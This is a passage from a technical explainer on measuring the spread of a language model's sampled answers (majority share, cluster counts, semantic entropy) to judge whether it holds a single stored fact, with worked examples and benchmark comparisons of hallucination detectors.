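# Using the spread of sampled answers to judge whether a language model holds a unique stored fact

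## What does it mean for a model to hold one stored answer, and why ask more than once?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token better. This process also stores a good deal of factual information in the weights. Researchers call the information a model can supply from its weights, without documents or search, its parametric knowledge. They examine it with closed-book questions, which are factual questions asked with no supporting text or tools.

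Suppose we ask a model what year a certain bridge opened, and it answers "1931". Is that the only answer it has, or one of several it might have given? A common test is to ask again, ten or a hundred times, and see whether the replies agree. People often conclude that the model holds one unambiguous answer if they do, and that it has no stored answer or several conflicting ones if they don't. How well the replies support either conclusion depends on how a model produces an answer.

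### From a question to a distribution over answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. The network takes the question as text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. It gives a token with score u the probability exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all tokens. "Charles" should be very likely. The program adds "Charles" to the text and runs the network again, and "Darwin" is now the most probable next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Charles" had probability 0.9 and "Darwin" had probability 0.98 after "Charles", then "Charles Darwin" would have probability of about 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to other answers, so the network assigns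 a question a distribution over possible answers.

At each step, a decoding method picks one token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and the result is called the greedy answer. Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the result is called a sample. A setting called temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw by dividing every token's score by a number τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The top token's probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 all four probabilities lie between 0.23 and 0.27. As τ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches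 1, so greedy decoding is usually called "temperature 0". Temperature therefore affects how much the sampled answers vary, whatever the model has stored.

The greedy answer is not always the model's most likely answer, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose that, for a question about a person, "John" has probability 0.4 as the first token and splits evenly into "John Smith" and "John Brown", while "Mary" has probability 0.35 and always continues as "Mary Jones". The greedy answer begins with "John" and has probability 0.2, although "Mary Jones" is the most likely full answer at 0.35. Greedy decoding also returns the same answer whether that answer's probability is 0.95 or 0.51, so the spread of sampled answers gives information that the greedy answer lacks.

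Repeating the greedy answer does not help, since greedy decoding in theory gives the same text every time. In practice the text can vary slightly, but for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that running one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. That can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Once the researchers removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

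### What a single reply leaves open

Here, a model holds a unique stored fact when a question has one right answer and the model's probability is concentrated on one meaning. We use meanings rather than strings because "Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" are the same answer, so their probabilities should be added. Here are three distributions a model might have over the opening year of the bridge, with invented numbers.

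| Shape | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 | All other years | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 88% |
| Two rival peaks | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.03 | about 46% |
| Flat spread | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.69 (23 years at 0.03 each) | about 5% |

The most probable year is 1931 in every row, so the greedy answer can't distinguish the rows. Neither can a single sample, because it doesn't show how many other years the model could have given. A second sample helps. The chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, which falls from 88% to 46% to 5% down the table. But two samples aren't enough, because they still agree nearly half the time when the model is split between two years.

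All three shapes occur in real models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Meta's LLaMA 2 which European country has fado as its national music, and every reply they list was Portugal. Their example of rival answers is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, got something close to a flat spread when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. The replies were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, but the first reply alone would have given a precise date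 and no sign of a problem.

The definition also requires a question with only one correct answer, which is harder to write than it looks. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions written to have one indisputable answer each. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met has to specify a city or a company, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. Questions had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and their answers could not change over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets similar rules for its closed-book part and also excludes yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. One asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic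 Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years, 2014 and 2015. A model that split its answers between them would seem to lack a single stored answer, even though every answer was correct.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) separates the strength of a memory, meaning how often the fact appeared in training, from its uniqueness, meaning whether the fact has one canonical representation or several competing ones. A memory can have either property without the other, since a much-discussed event may have a disputed date and an obscure event an undisputed one. Competing answers to one question within a model's parameters are called intra-memory conflict, but papers define it somewhat differently. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) traces it to contradictions in the training data and measures it by semantic entropy,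 which is how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, adopt a definition based on inconsistency inside the model, which appears when differently phrased questions receive different answers. These definitions may not cover the same cases, because a contradiction in the training data might not affect the answers, and answers might differ without one.

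### Three claims that agreement seems to support

If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, people may conclude that it has a single answer, that the answer is true, or that the model has stored it. Sampling directly tests only the first conclusion, because only that one is about the distribution of answers. Testing it requires enough samples and a way to decide which replies mean the same thing, but not knowledge of the right answer.

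Agreement among a model's sampled answers is some evidence that the answer is true, but does not guarantee it. When Wei and colleagues put each SimpleQA question to several OpenAI models 100 times at temperature 1, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. This tendency holds across thousands of questions but can fail on any one of them. A model trained on a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, so Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such consistent errors from the arbitrary ones that their method detects.

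The claim that the answer is stored concerns where it came from. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, distinguish encoding, which is having a fact in the weights, from recall, which is being able to produce it when asked. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it when given the passage of Wikipedia that leads up to it. For this measurement they switched off "thinking", the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer, because a model can also reach a correct answer by combining other facts or by an educated guess. Among their five categories is one for facts that a model gets right with thinking although the encoding test found no trace of them. Such an answer may be stable and true and still not be a memory. (It may also be a memory that the encoding test missed, as Calderon and colleagues allow.)

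These three claims are easy to confuse, partly because common definitions of knowledge combine them. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) defines known knowledge as the questions that a model answers correctly without context, though it notes that there is no single correct way to evaluate a system's knowledge. By that definition, a model that returns the same wrong date in every sample does not know the date, which seems right, but it falls into the same class as a model that returns a different date each time. The following sections discuss the three claims separately.

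### Who runs the test, and what they want from it

Much of the demand for testing whether a model holds a stored answer comes from experiments in which the context, the text supplied with the question, contradicts the model's memory. Fouilhé and colleagues use prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital is. A model that answers "London" may have followed the text over its memory, or it may have had no memory to override. To separate these cases, they also asked for each fact without the false statement. Models in the older GPT-2 family, and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors in the test, so their apparent preference for the text on that subject was mostly due to a lack of stored answers. For capitals, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85%, so they usually had a stored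 answer that conflicted with the text.

A check of that kind shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it produces no rival answer. Experiments of this type commonly assume that the model has just one answer for the text to contradict. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by having GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, generate three answers to each of 600 randomly chosen questions. The answers matched exactly for 148 questions and were synonyms for 391, together about 90% of the total. The other 61 questions were labelled "invalid/incorrect" and were unevenly spread across subjects, with 8 of 30 questions in art history and none of 30 in sociology or anthropology. Wang and colleagues concluded that dropping the assumption would not change their findings significantly. That is reasonable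 for an average over many questions, but agreement among three answers is weak evidence about a single question, since three samples from the two-peaked distribution in the table above would agree more than a fifth of the time. The label "invalid/incorrect" also refers to error where one would expect it to refer to disagreement, and so mixes the claim that there is one answer with the claim that it is true.

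*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model should decline to answer. The study needed some questions that the model could answer from memory and some that it could not. Kim and colleagues sampled several replies to each question and computed the fraction that were correct. They put questions with no correct replies in the group without parametric knowledge, and questions whose fraction was above a chosen threshold in the group with it.

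Researchers who fine-tune models have a different reason to ask a question more than once. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning on new facts makes a model more prone to invent things. To find out which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S, they put each question to the model in ten different prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 samples each time. When asked what kind of work a man named Scott McGrew does, the model gave greedy answers such as "film director" and "actor", but the right answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples. The fact would have seemed new if they had looked only at the greedy answers. The right answer never appeared for 36% of the facts, and as the model learned these facts in fine-tuning, its errors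 on other questions rose in proportion.

Developers mostly want a warning when an answer may be unreliable. They cannot check every reply, but they can sample a few more answers to the same question and look for disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could then refuse to answer, alert the user or consult an outside source. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate in medical work. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that the extra reliability requires roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer.

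Researchers compare such warning signals by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. Suppose a developer samples ten replies to each of five questions and scores each question by how many replies agree with the most common answer. Three of those most common answers are correct, with scores of 9, 8 and 5, and two are wrong, with scores of 6 and 3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model instead gave the wrong answer that scored 6 in all ten replies, its score would rise to 10. The correct answer would then score higher in only three of the six pairs,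 and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for a simpler measure that ignores meaning. They counted every wrong answer against the method, including those a model repeats consistently, so they regard the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

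## How is the spread of sampled answers measured?

To measure the spread of sampled answers, researchers fix a prompt, draw a number of answers (usually written M), and group the answers that mean the same thing. The simplest measure is the number of answers in the largest group. Researchers also count the groups, or compute an entropy, which takes account of how evenly the answers divide among them.

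### From a prompt to clusters

All M answers use the same prompt, because changing the wording can change the model's distribution over answers. Farquhar and colleagues used an instruction to answer in one brief but complete sentence, followed by the question. The model generates each answer from the prompt alone, so earlier answers can't influence later ones, and the answers differ only because of the random numbers used in sampling.

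Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, with two common restrictions on the choice of each token. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most probable tokens, here 50. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. These restrictions remove unlikely and often garbled continuations, but they can also remove rival answers. Suppose a model has produced "The bridge opened in" and gives "1931" a probability of 0.94 as the next token. Because that token alone exceeds the 0.9 total, nucleus sampling discards every other year and all ten replies give 1931. The replies then vary less than the model's own probabilities would predict. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but they measured how well it catches errors on average. A rival answer with a probability of 0.06 matters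 more to someone who wants to know whether the model has only one answer.

Experimenters usually draw one more answer at a low temperature, such as 0.1, and treat it as the model's actual reply. They grade this reply against a reference answer and use the other samples only to compute the spread score. With most measures, the score therefore applies to the question rather than the reply, and it stays the same even if the reply matches only a minority of the samples.

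The next step is to sort the M samples into answer clusters, each containing answers that mean the same thing in reply to the question. This can be hard, since "1998" and "1 October 1998" may or may not count as the same answer, but we will assume for now that the clusters are right.

### Majority share, number of clusters and discrete semantic entropy

Suppose that ten answers about the opening year of a bridge fall into three clusters: six for 1931, three for 1932 and one for 1933. The majority share is the fraction of samples in the largest cluster, which is 0.6. The number of clusters is 3. Discrete semantic entropy treats each cluster's share of the samples as its probability p, and adds up one term for each cluster:

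H = −Σ p ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to a discrete semantic entropy of about 0.90 nats. The entropy is zero when all ten answers share a cluster and about 2.30 nats (ln 10) when all ten differ in meaning. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure. For 0.90 nats it is about 2.5, so the answers are as spread out as if the model were choosing evenly among 2.5 different years.

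Entropy over exact wordings is higher for the same ten answers. Suppose the six replies for 1931 are three of "1931", two of "It opened in 1931" and one of "The bridge opened in 1931". The three for 1932 are two of "1932" and one of "In 1932", and the last reply is "1933". These six different strings have shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so their entropy is 1.70 nats. Differences in meaning account for 0.90 of this and differences in phrasing for the other 0.80. If all ten replies gave 1931 in different words, the wording entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, but the semantic entropy would be zero because the replies would differ only in phrasing.

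The three summaries of the clusters do not always agree about which answers are more scattered, as these ways of dividing ten answers show.

| Sizes of the clusters | Majority share | Number of clusters | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.23 |

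The majority share is the same for a 6–4 split as for a 6–1–1–1–1 split, although only the first has a strong rival answer. Entropy separates those two cases, but it is nearly the same for 8–1–1, which has a clear favourite, and 5–5, which has two equal rivals. Counting clusters makes 8–1–1 look more scattered than 5–5. The cluster sizes themselves, or at least the majority share and entropy together, are therefore a better guide to whether a model holds a single answer.

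### Weighting the clusters by token probabilities

Counting samples ignores the probability the model assigned to each one. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, and the original form of semantic entropy uses them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure with an example about the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Adding the probabilities of the first two, which mean the same thing, gives Paris 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

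In general, if P(s | x) is the probability of an answer s to a prompt x, the probability of a cluster c is the sum over all the wordings that belong to it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the wordings s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the clusters c

These formulas cover every answer the model could give, but the experimenter has only M samples. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the clusters they found so that they sum to 1. Suppose the sampled wordings in the bridge example have a total probability of 0.48 for 1931, 0.22 for 1932 and 0.05 for 1933. The remaining 0.25 belongs to wordings that were not sampled. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the semantic entropy is 0.83 nats, compared with 0.90 from the counts.

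Kuhn and colleagues had used a different estimate, the average of −ln P(c | x) over the clusters found. This average gives a cluster with one answer as much weight as a cluster with six, although they describe it as unbiased. If the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average would be 1.34 nats, but the entropy is 0.90. Averaging over the ten samples instead, so that the largest cluster counts six times, would give the right figure. Both papers call the result semantic entropy, but a cut-off chosen for one estimate does not apply to the other.

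Weighting by probability raises a further problem, because each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below 1. Long answers therefore tend to have very low probabilities and to contribute more to the entropy, even if the model is no less certain of their content. Length normalisation is the usual remedy. It replaces the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's N tokens with their mean:

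(1/N) Σ ln P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Suppose "1931" is a single token with probability 0.5, while "The bridge opened in 1931" has five tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the other four with 0.95 each. The probabilities of the two answers are 0.50 and 0.33. After length normalisation their weights are 0.50 and 0.80, so the longer answer counts for more. The weights also add up to 1.30, more than the maximum of 1 for probabilities, which is another reason Farquhar and colleagues rescale them.

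Length normalisation in effect assumes that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Both papers note that it has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, it made a large difference on CoQA, where some reference answers to the conversational questions about a passage are long, but no difference on TriviaQA, where the answers to the trivia questions are mostly single words or short phrases.

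The discrete form avoids the problem because it counts each answer as one sample, whatever its length. It also works for models whose providers do not release token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted form. As M grows, a cluster's share of the samples approaches the probability of drawing that meaning, which is the quantity needed to judge whether a model holds one answer. Length-normalised weights do not approach this probability, however many samples are drawn. With only ten samples, the shares are rough estimates.

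### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models from Meta, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which they asked closed-book, and CoQA, for which they supplied the passages. They sampled ten answers per question and marked the model's reply correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, the largest model produced an average of 1.89 clusters when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 there, compared with 0.79 for the number of clusters alone. On CoQA, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. For short factual questions, then, the number of different answers predicted correctness almost as well as semantic entropy, which also uses the answers' probabilities.

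Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with newer chat models and sentence-length answers. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, real Google searches (NQ-Open), life-science questions (BioASQ), questions written about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). They withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. This made the test closed-book, although the word problems call for calculation more than stored facts. They sampled ten answers per question from six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC was the 0.790 mentioned earlier, and the average for each family was between 0.78 and 0.81.

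Entropy over wordings, at 0.691, performed about as well as two methods that used known answers. One of them, P(True), puts the model's sampled answers and its main answer into a new prompt to test whether the model judges the main answer to be true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". With up to 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) averaged 0.698, though it improved with model size. The other method, a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state, averaged 0.687.

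Farquhar and colleagues also measured accuracy on the questions that remain when a system refuses to answer those with the highest scores. They tested this on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little online coverage. OpenAI did not then release GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used the discrete form. They turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Until about 20% of the claims had been rejected, rejecting those with the highest entropy left a more accurate set than rejecting those with the worst P(True) scores. Beyond that point, P(True) did slightly better.

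Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to sample it. They attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge in the model, but their experiments tested whether high entropy goes with wrong answers, not whether the facts were missing from the weights.

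Semantic entropy does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, for instance when a question has several acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little information. A model that divides its samples evenly between two correct years has the same semantic entropy as one that guesses evenly between two wrong years.

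### Where semantic entropy stands in the benchmarks of 2026

Several groups published broad comparisons of error-detection methods in 2026, and semantic entropy no longer leads. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. They tested two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the sampling methods used five samples at temperature 1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.761 across three sets of open-ended questions, which ranked it tenth of eleven sampling methods, but the differences were small. SelfCheckGPT, which compares the model's main reply with each sample, scored highest at 0.783. Deg, which measures how strongly each answer agrees with all the others without first grouping them into clusters, scored 0.782.

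Asking the model for its confidence helped more than summarizing the samples better. In one method Wang and Zhang tested, the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including a probability for "none of the above". A single reply scored 0.771, slightly more than semantic entropy with five samples, and averaging over repeated replies raised the score to 0.825. SteerConf, the best method overall at 0.826, asks the question under several prompts that urge the model to be more or less cautious. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how consistent that confidence is and by the share of replies that give the most common answer.

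On TriviaQA alone, semantic entropy scored 0.810 and 0.824 on the two Qwen3 models, but only 0.728 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.708 on GPT-5-mini. The last two models answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which makes it harder to recognise answers with the same meaning. Stronger models may also repeat a larger share of their errors in every sample.

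Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, found a similar weakness on a strong model. They tested 21 methods. Deg and EigV, a related method that uses a graded version of the cluster count, ranked best overall when models answered without reasoning first. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored between 0.699 and 0.814 on four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. The number of clusters scored slightly higher on all four, the reverse of what Kuhn and colleagues had found. But on DeepSeek-V3, Deg, EigV and the number of clusters all scored only about 0.57, not much better than chance. This could happen if the model's answers to most questions formed a single cluster, since many right and wrong answers would then have the same cluster count.

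Letting a model reason before it answers can change the results considerably. When Ou and colleagues prompted the smallest Qwen3 model to write out its reasoning on TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.699 to 0.806. Prompting for reasoning is useful for detecting errors but less useful for testing memory, since the model may have worked out some of the answers instead of recalling them.

Semantic entropy did worst in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 methods on 17 datasets. With five samples, it averaged between 0.587 and 0.660 on question answering across four Llama and Qwen3 models. Perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of a single reply and so takes much less compute, averaged between 0.666 and 0.760. A classifier trained on the models' internal states averaged between 0.740 and 0.810. These averages include multiple-choice questions and questions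 about a supplied passage, so they are weaker evidence about closed-book facts than the results on TriviaQA. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a much smaller test of 600 responses from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct responses than for wrong ones.

All these benchmarks rank methods by how well they predict errors, but the method that predicts errors best is not necessarily the best test of whether a model holds one answer. A method can score higher by catching wrong answers that the model repeats every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, adds a measure of how far other models disagree with the one under test. This raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.645 to 0.750 on a set of ambiguous questions, and the method did particularly well on tasks where models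 are confidently wrong. Other models can help expose an error that the tested model repeats in every sample, but the tested model's own distribution still has a single peak in that case, so a semantic entropy near zero is correct.

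## When do two differently worded answers count as the same answer?

The majority share and semantic entropy both depend on which answers the experimenter puts in the same cluster. The right grouping depends on how the answers differ and on what the test is for. For example, "1 October 1998" contains more information than "1998", so it is not obvious whether the two belong in the same cluster.

### How answers to one question can differ

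The simplest differences are in spelling and phrasing. "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" express the same fact, whatever the purpose of the test. "I think it could be 1931" also gives that year, but someone studying how models express confidence would want to count it separately.

Aliases are different names for the same thing. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about who owns a Paris Métro station. "RATP Group" and "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" are the same owner, so they count as the same answer unless the question is about the name itself. Two identical answers might also refer to different people, since "Alexandre Dumas" can mean the father, who wrote *The Three Musketeers*, or the son, who wrote *The Lady of the Camellias*.

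Answers can also differ in granularity, or how specific they are. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, ask where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. "The Barbican", "London" and "UK" are all correct. A developer who wants a warning of likely errors can treat these answers as agreeing, since they could all be true together. Granularity does matter to an experimenter who wants to contradict a model's memory with a text that dates an event to 15 June 1998. If the model has stored only the year, it has no stored day for the text to contradict.

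Two answers partly overlap when one contains only part of the other. Asked who discovered the structure of DNA, a model might name Watson and Crick in five samples and only Watson in the other five. This looks like an even split between two rivals if we compare whole answers. Counting each name separately describes the output better, because it shows that Watson appears in all ten samples and Crick in five. El Hamdani and colleagues grade lists name by name, using precision (the fraction of the names given that are right), recall (the fraction of the right names that are given) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two). If a footballer has played for four teams and a model lists three of them plus a wrong one, all three scores are 0.75, whereas exact matching of the whole list would give zero.

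Whether two close numbers count as the same answer depends on what they measure. Heights of 8,848 and 8,849 metres for Mount Everest probably reflect different surveys or rounding, and someone testing general knowledge would count them as the same. The years 1931 and 1932 are different answers. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, the two protein variants from the sotorasib example, are also different answers, although their names differ by only one letter.

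Answers that cannot both be right belong in separate clusters, whatever the clustering is used for. For example, "Hindi" and "Punjabi" are different answers to a question about the original language of an Indian television series.

### Matching strings and names

The simplest method is normalised exact match, which converts answers to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles such as "the", and checks whether the resulting strings are identical. It rarely merges different facts, but it separates answers that word the same fact differently, so it works best when the prompt asks for a bare year or a single name. Scoring the overlap between strings tolerates some differences in wording but can favour the wrong answer. El Hamdani and colleagues point out that the wrong answer "Paris" is closer as a string to the RATP's full name than "RATP Group" is.

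Another option is to check whether one answer contains the other. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, marked a reply correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. When they checked 750 of these decisions by hand, the rule was right on average in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The rule can fail when a reply mentions an answer only to reject it, since "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" contains "Earth". The result also depends on which answer is the reference, because "Tuckahoe marble" contains "marble" but not the reverse.

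Alias lists solve part of this problem by replacing every known name of an entity with one standard name, often the title of its Wikipedia article. "PSG" and "Paris SG" both become "Paris Saint-Germain". A name missing from the list still causes a false split, and a name that two entities share can cause a false merger. The lists also help little with answers that are descriptions or full sentences.

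### Two-way entailment

Semantic entropy was designed for free-form sentences, so it needs a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. The test includes the question because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris".

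Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They joined the question to each answer and compared each pair in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second.

The program then goes through the samples in order. It compares each answer with the first member of each existing cluster and adds it to the first cluster where the test succeeds in both directions. If none matches, the answer starts a new cluster. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if they all agree, the program needs to compare only nine. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

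Two-way entailment tends to separate answers when one of them adds a detail. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives six replies to a question about the third planet from the sun. The replies name Earth, Saturn or Mars, so they should form three clusters, but the entailment method produced five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the test failed in the other direction because the shorter reply does not mention Earth. Only one planet can be third from the sun, so a judge that made full use of the question would have accepted both directions. The same problem is likely when models add different background details to the same answer.

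### When "1998" matches two different dates

Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. The reference answer was 1998, and the model's main reply was 1 October 1998. Of the three samples they print, two give a full date and one gives only the year. Although a full date entails its year, the year does not entail a particular day, so their method put the answers in two clusters and flagged a confabulation. Entropy over wordings did not flag one, because the replies were nearly identical. They consider the flag a mistake, since the difference between the day and the year was probably irrelevant to the question.

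Suppose six of ten samples give the same full date and the other four give only its year. The entropy is zero if these count as one answer, but about 0.67 nats if they count as two, which is almost as high as for an even split between two conflicting years.

For claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They did this because DeBERTa missed more real matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Under this rule "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "15 June 1998", which contradict each other. Matching is therefore no longer transitive, and the grouping can depend on the order of the samples.

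Suppose four samples are "1998", three are "1 October 1998" and three are "15 June 1998". The table shows how the program described above would sort them.

| Rule | Sizes of the clusters | Majority share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| Looser rule, a full date comes first | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Looser rule, "1998" comes first | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

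If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and the conflict disappears. If a full date comes first, all the bare years are grouped with it, and that date seems to have more support than the other. In a random order, "1998" comes first in 40% of cases. The same ten answers can therefore suggest a unique fact or a contested one, depending only on their order.

None of the three rows describes the model well. It gives the same year in every sample, and when it gives a day, it splits evenly between two. We can report this by computing entropy separately for the year across all ten answers (zero) and for the day across the six that give one (0.69 nats). Asking "in what year" or "on what date", as SimpleQA's questions do, is simpler and avoids the problem.

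The same difficulty arises with answers other than dates. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that semantic entropy and similar measures need a relation that divides the answers into separate classes. Such a relation has to be symmetric and transitive, but Li and Du (2026) argue in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that ambiguity and varied phrasing often violate this requirement.

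### Embedding similarity with a cut-off

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Datta and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and clustered answers whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.75. They chose this cut-off after native speakers examined the results.

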